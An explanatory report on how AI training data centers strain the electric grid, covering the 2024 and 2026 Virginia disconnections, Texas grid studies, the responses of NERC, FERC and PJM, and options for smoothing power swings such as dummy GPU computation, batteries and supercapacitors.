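Sensors recorded the voltage disturbance from the East Coast to Chicago, Reuters reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026). At that point nobody had established a cause. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* blamed a single data center and presented the event as a sign that power plants cannot keep up with AI. Two weeks later, the preliminary findings described a failed line and many data centers, and the grid's immediate problem was too much power.

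Both events began with a disturbance on the grid, not a training cycle. The sites' settings would have had the same effect if the computers had been running at a steady load. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centers "are too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like" and should have stayed connected through an ordinary fault.

PJM had another loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025. In September 2026, PJM (2026) quoted its head of system operations, David Souder, calling this type of operation "unsustainable". The CIGRE US National Committee (2025) lists similar events on other grids, including a loss of about 1,500 megawatts in Texas and three events in Ireland, the largest of 321 megawatts.

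### How much sudden loss can a grid survive?

PJM coped with the loss of 3.8 gigawatts partly because it belongs to the enormous Eastern Interconnection. Texas runs a separate grid with few links to its neighbors. SemiAnalysis describes two ERCOT studies from May 2025 that tested what would happen there.

In the first, Luis Hinojosa of ERCOT found that losing more than about 2.6 gigawatts of demand at once would push the grid's frequency above 60.4 hertz, ERCOT's threshold for danger. If the loss were all in West Texas, the limit would be 2.0 gigawatts. Beyond these limits, generators may disconnect to avoid damage. If too many disconnect, the surplus of power becomes a shortage, the frequency falls, and a blackout can follow.

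Losing the same amount of demand raises the frequency more on a smaller grid. In the Texas simulation, each gigawatt of lost demand raised it by about 0.15 hertz, about six times the rise of 0.024 hertz per gigawatt in the Virginia event. If the July 2026 event were repeated in Texas, it would be well over the limit.

The second study, by Yunzhi Cheng, simulated a fault on a 345-kilovolt line in West Texas. At least 1.5 gigawatts of data centers disconnected in every case, and all 2.5 gigawatts in the region disconnected in the worst one. SemiAnalysis compares the danger to the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, although that grid lost 2.2 gigawatts of generation rather than demand.

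The grid's exposure is growing, as PJM (2026) says it already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computational loads and expects up to 30 more by 2030. Reconnection could also become a problem. NERC notes in its review that the 2024 sites came back without trouble, but if several gigawatts returned at once, generators would have to meet a jump in demand as abrupt as the original drop.

### Waveform distortion

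The grid's voltage should rise and fall in a smooth wave 60 times a second. Many electronic devices draw current in uneven pulses within each cycle, which adds smaller waves at multiples of 60 hertz, called harmonics. Engineers measure the result as total harmonic distortion:

distortion = √(V₂² + V₃² + V₄² + …) ÷ V₁

V₁ is the size of the main 60-hertz wave, and the other V terms are the sizes of the harmonics. If the third harmonic is 4% of the main wave and the fifth is 3%, the distortion is 5%. Harmonics heat motors and transformers and can shorten their lives. They don't depend on power swings, so a data center with constant demand can distort the voltage, and one with large swings may hardly distort it if its power supplies filter the current well.

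A December 2024 Bloomberg analysis of home sensor readings found that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted ones came from within 50 miles of significant data-center activity. Utilities disputed the accuracy of the readings and the analysis's assumptions.

Distance alone can't show whether data centers cause the distortion. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers almost 8,000 square miles, enough to include a whole metropolitan area with its factories, rooftop solar panels and car chargers. Data centers also cluster near cities, where most of the homes are, and a sensor in a home picks up distortion from the appliances around it. A stronger test would measure the current where a data center connects to the grid and compare the distortion nearby before and after the site opens.

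In a September 2026 proposal for grid projects, Dominion Energy (2026) said its high-voltage capacitor banks age faster because of harmonics, voltage spikes and frequent switching, "all of which we are experiencing". Dominion links the need for these banks to rising load in general and does not say how much of the distortion comes from data centers. Staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission shared an expert's concern about harmonics from large customers, but treated harmonics as a potential problem to allow for when setting rates.

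### Why the risk is hard to size

Planners simulate faults and oscillations to find out whether they would destabilize the grid. This requires a model of each large load that predicts how its demand will respond to changes in voltage or frequency. Malik's article cites a NERC finding that about three-quarters of the models for 33 gigawatts of data centers were inadequate. If the inadequate models covered sites of average size, planners lack a reliable model for about 25 gigawatts, more than six times the demand that left the grid in July 2026.

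If planners model a data center as a constant load, they can miss the danger completely, because the simulated data center will never disconnect during a fault. To reproduce the 2024 event, the model would have to include the rule about three dips in a minute, a setting that the owner chose and the utility may never have seen. NERC's review also found that the response varies with the type of UPS. Battery systems usually return their load to the grid moments after a dip, while systems that use a flywheel and a diesel engine generally stay on backup until someone switches them back.

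Studying oscillations requires different information. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* says standard studies treat large loads as constant or slowly changing, so they leave out the training cycle. For the faster oscillations, the simulation software is also a limitation. Yazdanpanah (2025), of ERCOT, explains that conventional grid models can't show harmonics or sub-synchronous oscillations because they assume a balanced system running at exactly 50 or 60 hertz and omit the fastest controls. More detailed software can, but it requires a model of how the site's power supplies work. When Fan and colleagues studied the Texas oscillation, neither the site's owner nor its utility had submitted such a model, partly because the industry had not agreed on one.

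Even a good model can go out of date, since the data center that Mishra and colleagues studied changed its power pattern several times in about a year. A software update or a new customer could change another data center's pattern even if its electrical equipment stayed the same.

In Cheng's study, the loss from the same fault ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 gigawatts, depending on the season and on how low he assumed the voltage could go before data centers disconnected. The limit for West Texas is 2.0 gigawatts, in the middle of that range.

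## What are regulators and grid operators now requiring?

As of early December 2026, Texas requires large data centers to ride through disturbances, which means staying connected to the grid while its voltage or frequency is briefly abnormal. NERC and PJM have proposed their own rules, which await federal approval. These rules mainly address mass disconnections like those in Virginia, not the power swings in Malik's article. Neither NERC's standards, as drafted in August, nor PJM's proposal limits how far or how fast a data center's demand can swing, and neither covers sites with no grid connection.

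### Who makes the rules

NERC writes the reliability standards for the US grid, and its industry members vote on them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, then decides whether to approve them. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject and set a deadline. Once FERC approves a standard, either body can enforce it.

Regional grid operators such as PJM set many of the terms for connecting to their grids in documents called tariffs, which FERC must also approve. If FERC suspects a tariff is inadequate, it can issue a "show cause" order, which requires the operator to defend the tariff or change it. In Texas, NERC's standards apply, but the state's Public Utility Commission, not FERC, approves ERCOT's own rules.

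### NERC's alert in May

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the highest of its three levels. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to data centers cutting their demand on their own initiative and to "significant oscillations". Both happen within seconds, which leaves grid operators little or no time to respond.

NERC sent the alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), to the organizations that plan, own and operate the transmission grid. It did not send the alert to data-center owners as such, because it did not yet have a category for registering them. The table summarizes the seven actions in the alert.

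| Action | Who should take it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Modeling | Grid planners | Collect data on each site's UPS settings, protective devices, cooling load, intended use and expected maximum ramp rate |
| 2. Studies | Grid planners | Find out how much more computational load an area can take, and which faults could make many sites leave at once |
| 3. Changes to a site | Planning coordinators | Review a site again if it grows, changes its settings or switches use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training |
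| 4. Commissioning | Transmission owners | Where possible, test new sites at full load and no load, and with the voltage 10% above and below normal |
| 5. Faults | Grid planners and transmission owners | Prevent ordinary faults from cutting off sites, and work with customers to improve ride-through as far as their equipment allows |
| 6. Recording | Transmission owners | Install devices that record how each site behaves during disturbances |
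| 7. Communication | Grid operators | Set up direct contact with sites so that operators can give them instructions |

Recipients had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and answer its questions by 3 August, but the alert's actions are voluntary, and NERC cannot penalize anyone for not taking them.

Ramp rate appears only in the alert's first action, as a figure to collect in megawatts per minute. That unit suits a site that starts up gradually but not a training job. When a job crashed on the 40-megawatt cluster that Jensen and colleagues described, demand fell at a rate equal to about 11,600 megawatts per minute. Readings taken a minute apart would show the same crash as at most 40 megawatts per minute, and might show almost no ramp for a job that swings every two seconds. The alert does not specify the interval over which to measure ramp rate.

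The fifth action also has a gap. Under it, planners should make sure that ordinary faults do not cut off customers, but NERC does not count a customer's own decision to switch to backup power as a cutoff. Such switches caused the Virginia events. The alert addresses them through the studies in the second action and voluntary cooperation with customers.

Most of the 33 questions asked how much work each action would take and whether the recipient would adopt it in 2026, 2027, 2028 or later. NERC must give FERC an anonymized report on the answers. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation for companies on the Texas grid 18 days after the deadline, does not include any results. After an earlier, lower-level alert, NERC had concluded that the organizations generally lacked adequate processes for handling computational loads, which is consistent with the poor computer models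 mentioned in Malik's article.

### FERC sets deadlines

On 18 June, in one of two actions that summer, FERC issued PJM a show-cause order about large loads. FERC asked whether PJM needed extra requirements for ride-through, ramp rates and how sites return to the grid, according to Egan and Choi (2026), two PJM engineers who presented the operator's response.

In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (16 July 2026), FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by 31 December. NERC had already planned to file by then, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". FERC also expected rules for registering data centers by the same date and ordered NERC to submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

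The order contains no technical limits. FERC wanted NERC to start with measures that could reduce known risks soon, and to allow for changes as the industry gains experience. Six days later, nearly four gigawatts of data centers disconnected from the grid in Virginia.

### What NERC's standards contain

In August, NERC (2026) opened three new standards and two revised ones for comment and a vote. The revisions mostly prevent overlap between the old rules on connecting customers and the new ones. Meier says the drafters concentrated on processes they could finish in 2026 and left out technical details that are still changing or may need to differ by region.

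| Standard | Main requirements in the August drafts |
|---|---|
| CLO-001: connection, studies and modeling | Planners must study new sites and major changes. Owners must show that their models match the settings of the installed equipment. |
| CLO-002: operating data and communication | Sites must supply data to grid operators, stay in contact with them and follow their instructions. |
| CLO-003: protection and recording | Owners must have a process for setting protective equipment. Recorders must capture all three phases of the supply at the main transformer or the point of connection. |

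NERC would therefore judge compliance by studies, documents and recordings, not by how a site's demand behaves. A data center's demand could swing by hundreds of megawatts every two seconds, and the site would still comply if its owner modeled and recorded the swings properly.

The data could still help with oscillations, because owners would have to describe what their computers are for or how they are expected to behave, which would warn planners about large training jobs. But routine updates would be due only every 13 months, and the main oscillation frequency at the Virginia data center that Mishra and colleagues studied changed several times in about a year. Each planning coordinator would decide which changes require an earlier update, and a new training job with a different step length might not require one.

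Voice instructions are too slow to stop a site from disconnecting during a fault, but they could end an oscillation that lasts for minutes. In the 2024 Texas case, the oscillation stopped when the owner reduced the load.

The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October, as Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. They still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. In August, Brinckman (2026) estimated in *NERC Computational Load Standards* that FERC would approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027.

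### Which sites would NERC's standards cover?

NERC first proposed registering sites of 20 megawatts or more connected at 60 kilovolts or above. After receiving comments, it raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. Brinckman, of the utility CenterPoint Energy, shows how much of the 79.5 gigawatts of US data-center load expected by the end of 2027 each option would cover.

| Threshold | Load covered | Load left out |
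|---|---|---|
| 50 megawatts | 68.2 gigawatts (86%) | 11.3 gigawatts |
| 75 megawatts | 64.0 gigawatts (80%) | 15.5 gigawatts |

The 4.3-gigawatt difference is slightly more than the demand that left the grid in July 2026. Even the lower threshold excludes nearly three times that much demand, so a group of 40-megawatt sites with the same UPS settings could cause a large disconnection without any of them having to register.

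### NERC's next step on ride-through

NERC has left ride-through to a later standard, and its large-loads working group drafted a formal request for one in August. The proposed scope includes staying connected when voltage or frequency is abnormal or frequency changes quickly. It also covers how much current a site draws during a disturbance and how its demand recovers afterward. Meier's list of what the scope includes does not mention a limit on oscillations during normal operation.

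The group recommends one voltage requirement for the whole country but separate frequency requirements for each major grid. Separate frequency requirements make sense because the same loss of demand changes the frequency much more on Texas's smaller grid.

### Texas and PJM

For voltage, the group would start from Texas's rules, known as NOGRR282. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved them, and they took effect in August 2026, according to Cooper (2026) in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*. They set voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for large computational loads, according to *Large Load Risk* by Texas RE, which oversees compliance with NERC's standards in the Texas region.

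PJM began to consider similar rules after the July disconnection, the largest of its kind in PJM's history according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). PJM's September draft, *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026), covers sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. PJM filed its proposal with FERC on 16 November and asked for it to take effect on 16 January 2027.

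Voltage ride-through rules usually set a minimum time that a site must stay connected at each level of abnormal voltage, with shorter times for deeper dips. A requirement to stay connected at 25% of normal voltage for a tenth of a second would have covered any one of the dips in Virginia in 2024, but it would not have stopped sites from disconnecting after they counted three dips. Sites also need to tolerate high voltage, which caused the second wave of disconnections in Virginia in July 2026. A frequency requirement alone would probably have changed little that day, because the frequency rose only slightly.

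PJM says its proposed standards would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had followed them. But the proposal covers only part of what FERC asked about in June. PJM says it will develop ramp-rate requirements and address other aspects of data centers' performance later, with advice from the industry.

The table shows where each measure stands.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
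|---|---|---|
| NERC's Level 3 alert | Issued in May; recipients had to reply, but the actions are voluntary | Models, studies, testing, recording and communication; collects ramp rates without limiting them |
| Texas's NOGRR282 | In force since August | Voltage and frequency ride-through |
| NERC's CLO standards | Filed with FERC in November | Studies, data, communication and recording; no limit on swings or ramp rates in the August drafts |
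| PJM's tariff changes | Filed with FERC in November | Voltage and frequency ride-through; ramp rates left for later |
| NERC's ride-through standard | Planned; drafting expected in 2027 | Ride-through and recovery after a fault |

### Existing sites and the cost of compliance

Under PJM's proposal, a new site must show that it complies before it can connect and operate. Existing sites get one year from the date the rules take effect or from the start of commercial operation, whichever is later. If FERC accepts PJM's proposed effective date, a data center already running would have until 16 January 2028 to comply.

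NERC may be more lenient. It has requested a ride-through standard with a tiered schedule that treats sites already operating or with signed connection agreements separately from new ones. Owners in the first group bought their equipment before these requirements existed, so they have a reasonable argument for more time. But a complete exemption for existing sites would also cover the ones that caused the July event.

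The cost for each site depends on what has to change. A technician may be able to cheaply change a setting that makes a UPS leave the grid, such as the three-dip count in 2024, but the owner may need to replace equipment that cannot tolerate a deep dip.

Cooling is a harder case because staying connected at low voltage can strain the motors in pumps, fans and compressors. NERC's working group has left the drafters to decide how to treat cooling load.

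### Owners, operators and tenants

A data center's owner often doesn't control its computers. In April, NERC proposed a single category of registered company, but in August it proposed two (NERC, 2026). A Computational Load Owner owns and maintains the site, and a Computational Load Operator runs it. In *Computational Load Accountability Mapping, Top 10 Questions*, the consultancy Ampyx Cyber advises companies to work out who holds each responsibility before a grid event forces them to.

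Two categories, owner and operator, may not be enough for a site like Abilene, where Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI each have a different role. The company that maintains the electrical equipment can change the UPS settings, so it makes sense to hold that company responsible for ride-through. But power swings depend on the training software, which the tenant controls. If the tenant is neither the registered owner nor the operator, a future limit on swings would bind it only through its contract with one of them.

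### Would the rules slow new connections?

Data-center developers and the federal government both want quick connections to the grid. FERC's work on large loads grew out of an October 2025 request from the US energy secretary for reforms to connect them in a "timely and orderly" way.

Alan Cooper, who runs ON.energy, argues that firm rules can protect the grid without slowing development, and says the first sites built to Texas's standard are about to open. His company develops power infrastructure and could benefit from stricter requirements. The sites suggest that developers can build to the standard, but they can't show how well the standard works until they have been through real faults.

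The more prominent dispute over speed concerns a separate PJM proposal to study new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. PJM says the plan would halve the process time. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that it would slow connections for both generators and customers. PJM could change the connection queue without changing its ride-through rules.

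### Do the rules protect a data center's own equipment?

Federal reliability standards protect a data center's own equipment only indirectly. FERC can order these standards for the bulk power system, the network of large power plants and high-voltage lines that serves the public. A cracked turbine behind a customer's meter matters under the standards only if it affects that network.

Ride-through rules could spare some equipment, because a site that stays connected during a fault does not have to start its diesel generators or move its whole load onto them. The recorders in CLO-003 could also help investigators compare a site's power swings with damage to its machines. But a recorder at the main transformer measures the site's exchange with the grid, so it can't show how much each on-site generator's shaft twisted.

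Even a future ramp-rate limit could fail to protect a data center's own equipment if PJM measured compliance only at the grid connection. An owner might meet the limit by making on-site generators follow the slower changes in demand, which would smooth the flow from the grid but wear the generators more. Batteries could avoid that trade-off, but the rule wouldn't require them.

These standards do not cover off-grid sites, where the swings are hardest on generators. NERC's definition of a computational load site includes only sites with equipment connected to the bulk power system. This excludes Vantage's off-grid data center in Sterling, and would exclude Colossus 2 if it still has no grid connection. Project Kilby in West Texas will also start without one. Until it connects, the limits on its power swings will depend on its equipment makers and on the contracts between Joulent, Chevron and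 Microsoft.

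## Which fixes smooth the swings, and what does each cost?

Operators can steady demand with software, or they can store energy in the racks or at the edge of the site so that swings don't reach the generators. The strongest field result so far comes from software that Meta runs on a large training cluster. The software needs no new equipment, but it uses extra electricity and may stop working when a job crashes. Batteries cost more at first but probably less over their lifetime, and can also handle crashes and long stalls. How well they work depends heavily on how quickly their controls respond.

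### Software that fills the pauses

Dummy computation keeps GPUs' power from dropping while they wait for one another. The GPUs run arithmetic with no useful results.

Ardestani and colleagues write that Meta's engineers first considered starting the filler only when a pause began. That would have required large changes to PyTorch, the framework developers use to write training programs, and Meta's power monitoring was too slow to trigger the filler on time. So the company runs the filler on every GPU throughout the job.

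The filler works only on numbers in the chip's registers, its smallest and fastest storage, so it doesn't compete with training for memory. It also times its own instructions. If they take longer than a preset limit, the filler stops running on that part of the chip, because the training job probably needs the same arithmetic units. A GB200 can draw nearly 800 watts this way, and training slows by less than 3%. Engineers turn the system on with one setting.

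Meta reports that the filler "completely mitigated" the pulses from training on a cluster that spanned a whole data-center region. No battery study has shown this on a cluster that large. But if Meta measured the pulses with its rack meters, which average power over a second, it could have missed faster ripples.

Crashes are harder to smooth because the filler starts with the training job and may also stop with it. Demand would then fall as steeply as it would without the filler. Jensen and colleagues similarly object that with any software smoothing, the full swing reaches the equipment upstream if the detection or control fails.

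Google's compiler change for its TPUs, described earlier, is also a software fix. Lyu and colleagues put the reduction in power swings at 47% when engineers tune the settings well. That would cut a 20-megawatt swing to 10.6 megawatts, which could still be too much for a small islanded site. The method requires engineering time rather than hardware, but it suits a company like Google that controls both the chip and its compiler.

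Developers can also fill some pauses with useful work from another job. This wastes less electricity, but it can't guarantee steady demand because the second job won't always have the right amount of work ready when a pause comes.

### Is dummy computation a waste of electricity?

Take Shannon Miller's one-gigawatt site, where demand drops by 500 megawatts during each pause. If the pauses take up a fifth of the time, filling them completely requires an average of 100 megawatts. Over a year, that is:

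100 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 876 gigawatt-hours

The filler adds 11% to the site's electricity use, roughly as much as 80,000 homes consume. It costs about $44 million a year at $50 per megawatt-hour, and twice that at the $100 Jensen and colleagues assume.

The slowdown could cost more than the electricity. At Abilene's capital cost per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site would write off about $7.6 billion a year over five years. If training ran 3% slower, which is Meta's upper limit, about $230 million of that would be wasted each year. The real loss could be much smaller, but an operator should measure it before worrying about the power bill.

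A battery could do the same job using less electricity. To hold the site's draw at its 900-megawatt average, it would charge at 400 megawatts during pauses and discharge at 100 megawatts the rest of the time. Its price can be roughly estimated from Tesla's *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025), a set of slides for ERCOT's large-load working group. Tesla puts a diesel generator at $800–1,000 per kilowatt, plus 2.5% of that a year for maintenance, which comes to $1,200–1,500 per kilowatt over 20 years. Tesla says its Megapack, a container-sized battery, is competitive with this for about 16 hours of backup at half load.

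Sixteen hours at half load takes eight kilowatt-hours of storage per kilowatt of rating. The implied price is $150–190 per kilowatt-hour after the 50% tax credit Tesla assumes, or about twice that without it. The Megapack in the slides delivers 2 megawatts and holds 4 megawatt-hours, so the site would need 200 of them, which would cost $240–300 million before any credit.

| | Filling every pause | 400-megawatt battery |
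|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | Little beyond engineering time | $240–300 million |
| Yearly cost of equipment | None | $24–31 million over 20 years at 8% interest |
| Yearly cost of extra electricity | $44 million | About $3.5 million if the battery loses 10% of what it stores |
| Effect on training | Up to 3% slower | None |

The battery is cheaper even with interest, so using dummy computation for years is wasteful. It is easier to justify as a temporary measure. SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigawatt of inference brings in $100 billion a year, so $44 million is less than four hours of revenue, and losing a turbine could cost far more. If filling only part of each pause makes the swing small enough, an operator can also use proportionally less electricity.

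The full amount of filler would also add about 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if its power came from an efficient gas plant, which emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

### What Nvidia builds into its racks

Nvidia's GB300 racks combine capacitors with controls that limit how fast power rises and falls. When a job starts, the firmware caps the GPUs' power and raises the cap gradually. When the job ends, the GPUs do dummy work so that their power falls slowly instead of dropping straight to idle. This handles the start and end of a job well, but the dummy work uses extra energy.

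The capacitors handle faster changes, which last up to about 60 milliseconds, according to Jensen and colleagues. They make the power change more gradual at the start and end of a training pause but store too little energy to smooth the whole pause.

The protection comes with the rack, so an operator doesn't have to find space for it or wait for a separate delivery. Older racks don't have it, so a site that uses them needs another solution, as does a site whose swings come mainly from long stalls.

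Batteries in the racks can cover longer pauses if they react in time. In some proposals, software detects a change in demand and triggers the battery. But rack sensors can take up to a second to report the change, and a short pause may be over by then.

### EasyRider: a battery that reacts without software

Jensen and colleagues at Stanford designed EasyRider to avoid that delay. It sits between a rack and the direct-current supply that feeds it, and has three main parts:

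- A filter made of coils and capacitors removes the fastest ripples.
- A voltage regulator keeps the rack's voltage steady.
- A battery, with its own converter, supplies or absorbs power during slower changes.

When the rack's demand jumps, the battery immediately makes up the whole difference. Its contribution then fades, and the outside supply gradually takes over:

share still supplied by the battery after t seconds = e^(−0.1t)

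After ten seconds the battery supplies 37% of the original change, and after 30 seconds about 5%. If demand falls, the battery charges and the same process runs in reverse.

Analog circuits control this response, so software doesn't have to detect the change first. In the active-filter paper from September 2026, Jensen and colleagues show that one resistor and one capacitor set the ramp limit. With the values they chose, the rack's draw can change by no more than 10% of its rated power per second.

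The same rule determines how much a swing shrinks at each frequency. About 3% of a swing gets through at 0.5 hertz, and about a third gets through at 0.045 hertz, the frequency of the deepest dips in the team's test trace. EasyRider lets part of the slow changes through because it only has to make them gradual enough for generators to follow.

The active-filter paper also gives formulas for the size of the battery. Together they imply a simple rule:

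minimum stored energy = (size of the change in power)² ÷ (maximum ramp rate)

If a 40-megawatt job crashes and the site may not change its demand faster than 2 megawatts per second, the batteries must absorb 800 megajoules, or about 220 kilowatt-hours. If the operator uses only a tenth of their capacity to reduce wear, that capacity must be 2.2 megawatt-hours. At 0.5 megawatts per second, the ramp rate of the 200-megawatt turbine described earlier, both the energy absorbed and the capacity needed would be four times as large. The batteries must also charge or discharge at 40 megawatts, which is the harder requirement for many battery types.

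The Stanford team built a 10-kilowatt prototype and tested it with a training trace from H100 servers. The prototype kept the ramp rate within the 10% limit. It also kept variation at frequencies above 2 hertz within a strict limit that the team chose to protect generators and turbines. Its output closely matched the predictions of a simple mathematical model.

After a few hours, small errors and energy losses had pushed the battery's charge from 50% to 62%. If this had continued, the battery would have had no room to absorb another drop in demand. A small program that adjusts the charge every five seconds brought it back to 50% in about 20 minutes. The program makes only slow corrections, so the battery can still smooth swings if the program fails.

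The parts cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. At that price, equipping a 132-kilowatt rack would cost $46,000, or about 1.25% of the $3.7 million that Jensen and colleagues estimate for a GB200 rack. A gigawatt of racks would cost $350 million, slightly more than the site battery in the earlier example. Mass production could make the parts cheaper, but the price of a commercial product would also have to cover labor, testing and profit.

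The team found that EasyRider used 19% less energy than dummy computation. They compared the two on an old server with two GPUs, and much of the difference came from a warm-up of about 41 seconds before the job. That warm-up would hardly matter on a job that runs for weeks, so the 19% shouldn't be applied to a large site.

The two papers use the same prototype, so they count as one test. The team tested it with recorded power traces, not a connected modern rack. The design's main advantage is that it protects the wiring, transformers and UPS between the racks and the edge of the site, which a large outdoor battery cannot do. If one unit fails, only one rack's swings get through.

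### Large batteries at the edge of the site

A site battery smooths the combined demand of all the racks. Its electronics can work in two ways. A measurement-based controller detects a change in demand and adjusts the battery's output to cancel it. A grid-forming battery produces its own steady voltage, as a generator does, so extra current flows from it automatically when demand rises.

With grid-forming control, a sudden change splits between the battery and the outside supply according to their impedance, which is their opposition to alternating current:

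battery's share ≈ supply impedance ÷ (supply impedance + battery impedance)

The battery takes a third of the change if the supply has half the battery's impedance, and two-thirds if the supply has twice as much. The battery therefore helps most on a weak grid or an island, where generators need the most protection.

Tesla combines both methods and says the Megapack removes at least 70% of the variation. Lyu and colleagues cite another study in which grid-forming batteries compensated for only 40–60%, depending on the grid. Both results could be right, because the share depends on the supply and the controls as well as the battery.

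Tesla's slides also present field results from smoothing an AI training load of more than 25 megawatts. They compare a generator's power, frequency, bearing movement and gearbox vibration with the Megapacks on and off. The bearing and gearbox data are valuable because most studies include only electrical measurements. But Tesla does not name the site, and it made the slides to help sell batteries.

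Holbrook and colleagues gave no source for their figure for the swings at Colossus 1, 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Tesla quotes Musk giving the same figure for xAI's Memphis data center in an August 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Musk added that "the electrical system freak out about that." So the head of xAI had described the swings publicly two years before Malik's article, although the quotation doesn't mention cracked turbines.

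Tesla expects a Megapack used for smoothing to last more than 20 years, compared with about one year for a five-minute UPS battery. The Megapack figure comes from a model and fits the evidence that larger batteries tolerate shallow cycling better, but Tesla profits if operators buy Megapacks instead of relying on the UPS batteries they already have.

### Why a ten-millisecond delay matters

A battery that responds late can add to a swing instead of cancelling it. If it copies a wave of frequency f perfectly but acts T seconds late, the share that remains is:

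remaining share = 2 × |sin(180° × f × T)|

For a delay of ten milliseconds, the result depends on the frequency:

| Frequency of the power swing | Share remaining |
|---|---|
| 0.5 hertz | 3% |
| 5 hertz | 31% |
| 15.7 hertz | 95% |
| 20 hertz | 118% |

A simple measurement-based controller can therefore smooth the power swings from ordinary training steps well but barely reduce vibration at 15.7 hertz, which EPRI calculated to be a natural frequency of the thermal plant's shaft. It makes swings above about 16.7 hertz worse.

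In a September 2026 study, Lyu and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory examined a faster but more delicate method. Their controller measures the alternating current at the data center's UPS from moment to moment and signals the battery to inject an opposing current. In simulation, this worked perfectly when there was no delay. A major US battery manufacturer told the researchers that it can keep the delay within ten milliseconds, but that is still far too long for this method to work unaided. A 60-hertz wave goes through six-tenths of a cycle in ten milliseconds, so the battery's current would arrive 216 degrees out of step.

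The researchers used prediction to solve most of the problem. The main wave has a known frequency, so the controller can use the wave's latest value and slope to estimate its value ten milliseconds later. A second calculation extrapolates the wave's size, which changes as the GPUs start and stop.

They tested this in a simulation with a 300-megawatt battery and a training load based on the trace that Choukse and colleagues published:

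| | Without the battery | With the battery and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Largest range of demand | 375 megawatts | 47 megawatts |
| Fastest ramp, averaged over one second | 372 megawatts per second | 21 megawatts per second |

The battery removed 95% of the fluctuation overall, and 90% with delays of about 20 milliseconds. But the fluctuations that reached the grid grew by 24% between 10 and 30 hertz, and became nearly ten times as large between 30 and 60 hertz. This barely changed the overall figure because less than 0.4% of the fluctuation energy was originally above 10 hertz.

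That side effect matters more at a site with its own turbines, because large turbine shafts can resonate between 5 and 55 hertz. In two other simulated workloads, the controller cut power swings in the 10–30 hertz range by 77%, so it doesn't always amplify them. An operator should compare the remaining frequencies with the natural frequencies of the site's shafts rather than rely on an overall percentage reduction.

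### Supercapacitors, spinning machines and fuel cells

Supercapacitors store more energy than ordinary capacitors and can charge and discharge very quickly, but they run out much sooner than batteries. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) pairs them with a battery. The controller sends the fast part of each swing to the supercapacitors and the slow part to the battery, then adjusts both using a short forecast of demand. In a simulated grid with 140 connection points, the frequency deviation at the worst-affected generator fell from 15.1 to 1.3 thousandths of a hertz. The forecast may be a weakness, because crashes and stalls are hard to predict.

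Companies also sell supercapacitors as a grid device called an E-STATCOM, which can correct voltage too. Tesla says it has the same 20-year life and land use as a Megapack but is unlikely to smooth slow swings. Tesla sells a competing product, but the limit is real, because filling a ten-second stall takes ten times as much energy as filling a one-second pause.

A synchronous condenser is a large spinning machine with no turbine driving it and no load on its shaft. It supports the voltage and adds inertia, and builders can attach a flywheel to add more. Its speed has to match the grid's frequency, however, so it can release very little of its energy. As the frequency falls from 60 to 59.5 hertz, the machine gives up only 1.7%:

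1 − (59.5 ÷ 60)² = 0.017

A 500-megawatt condenser with eight seconds of stored energy holds 4,000 megajoules. It could release about 66 megajoules over that range, enough to cover a 500-megawatt jump for 0.13 seconds. That gives batteries and governors a little more time to respond, but it can't fill a one-second pause. Condensers also typically lose 1–2% of their rating as heat and friction, which would cost $2–4 million a year for this one at $50 per megawatt-hour.

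A flywheel connected through power electronics can change speed freely. If it slows to half speed, it releases 75% of its energy, about 45 times as much as the condenser does over the half-hertz drop. Flywheels also tolerate frequent cycling well, so they suit swings that last seconds. But they store little energy for their price and constantly lose some of it to friction, which makes them a poor choice for hours of backup.

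Fuel cells generate electricity chemically and have no turbine shaft to twist. Many types still need help with fast swings, because a cell can be damaged if its electrical load rises before enough fuel arrives. Supercapacitors can supply the difference until the fuel flow catches up. Buying fuel cells only to smooth swings means paying for an entire power plant, so combining them with supercapacitors makes the most sense where a site needs new generation anyway.

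### New transformers and the national laboratory's test bed

Nvidia plans to introduce 800-volt servers in 2027. Heron Power's solid-state transformers for these servers would convert high-voltage alternating current from the site's distribution lines directly into the direct current that the racks use. Each one would replace a conventional transformer and several later conversions.

This kind of transformer has electronic switches that can control how much current the site draws, but it stores very little energy itself. If the racks suddenly need less power, it must cut its draw within milliseconds or send the surplus into storage. To smooth a training pause, it therefore needs a battery or large capacitors on the direct-current side. The transformer would make this storage easier to connect, because batteries also supply direct current.

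The National Laboratory of the Rockies could use its Agora test bed to run the same training trace through competing products and measure both the power and the strain on a generator. That would be more useful than comparing vendors' percentages. The lab's earlier experiment with batteries and fuel cells supports the idea of absorbing swings before they reach a machine, but it doesn't show how well a battery would work at a gigawatt-scale site.

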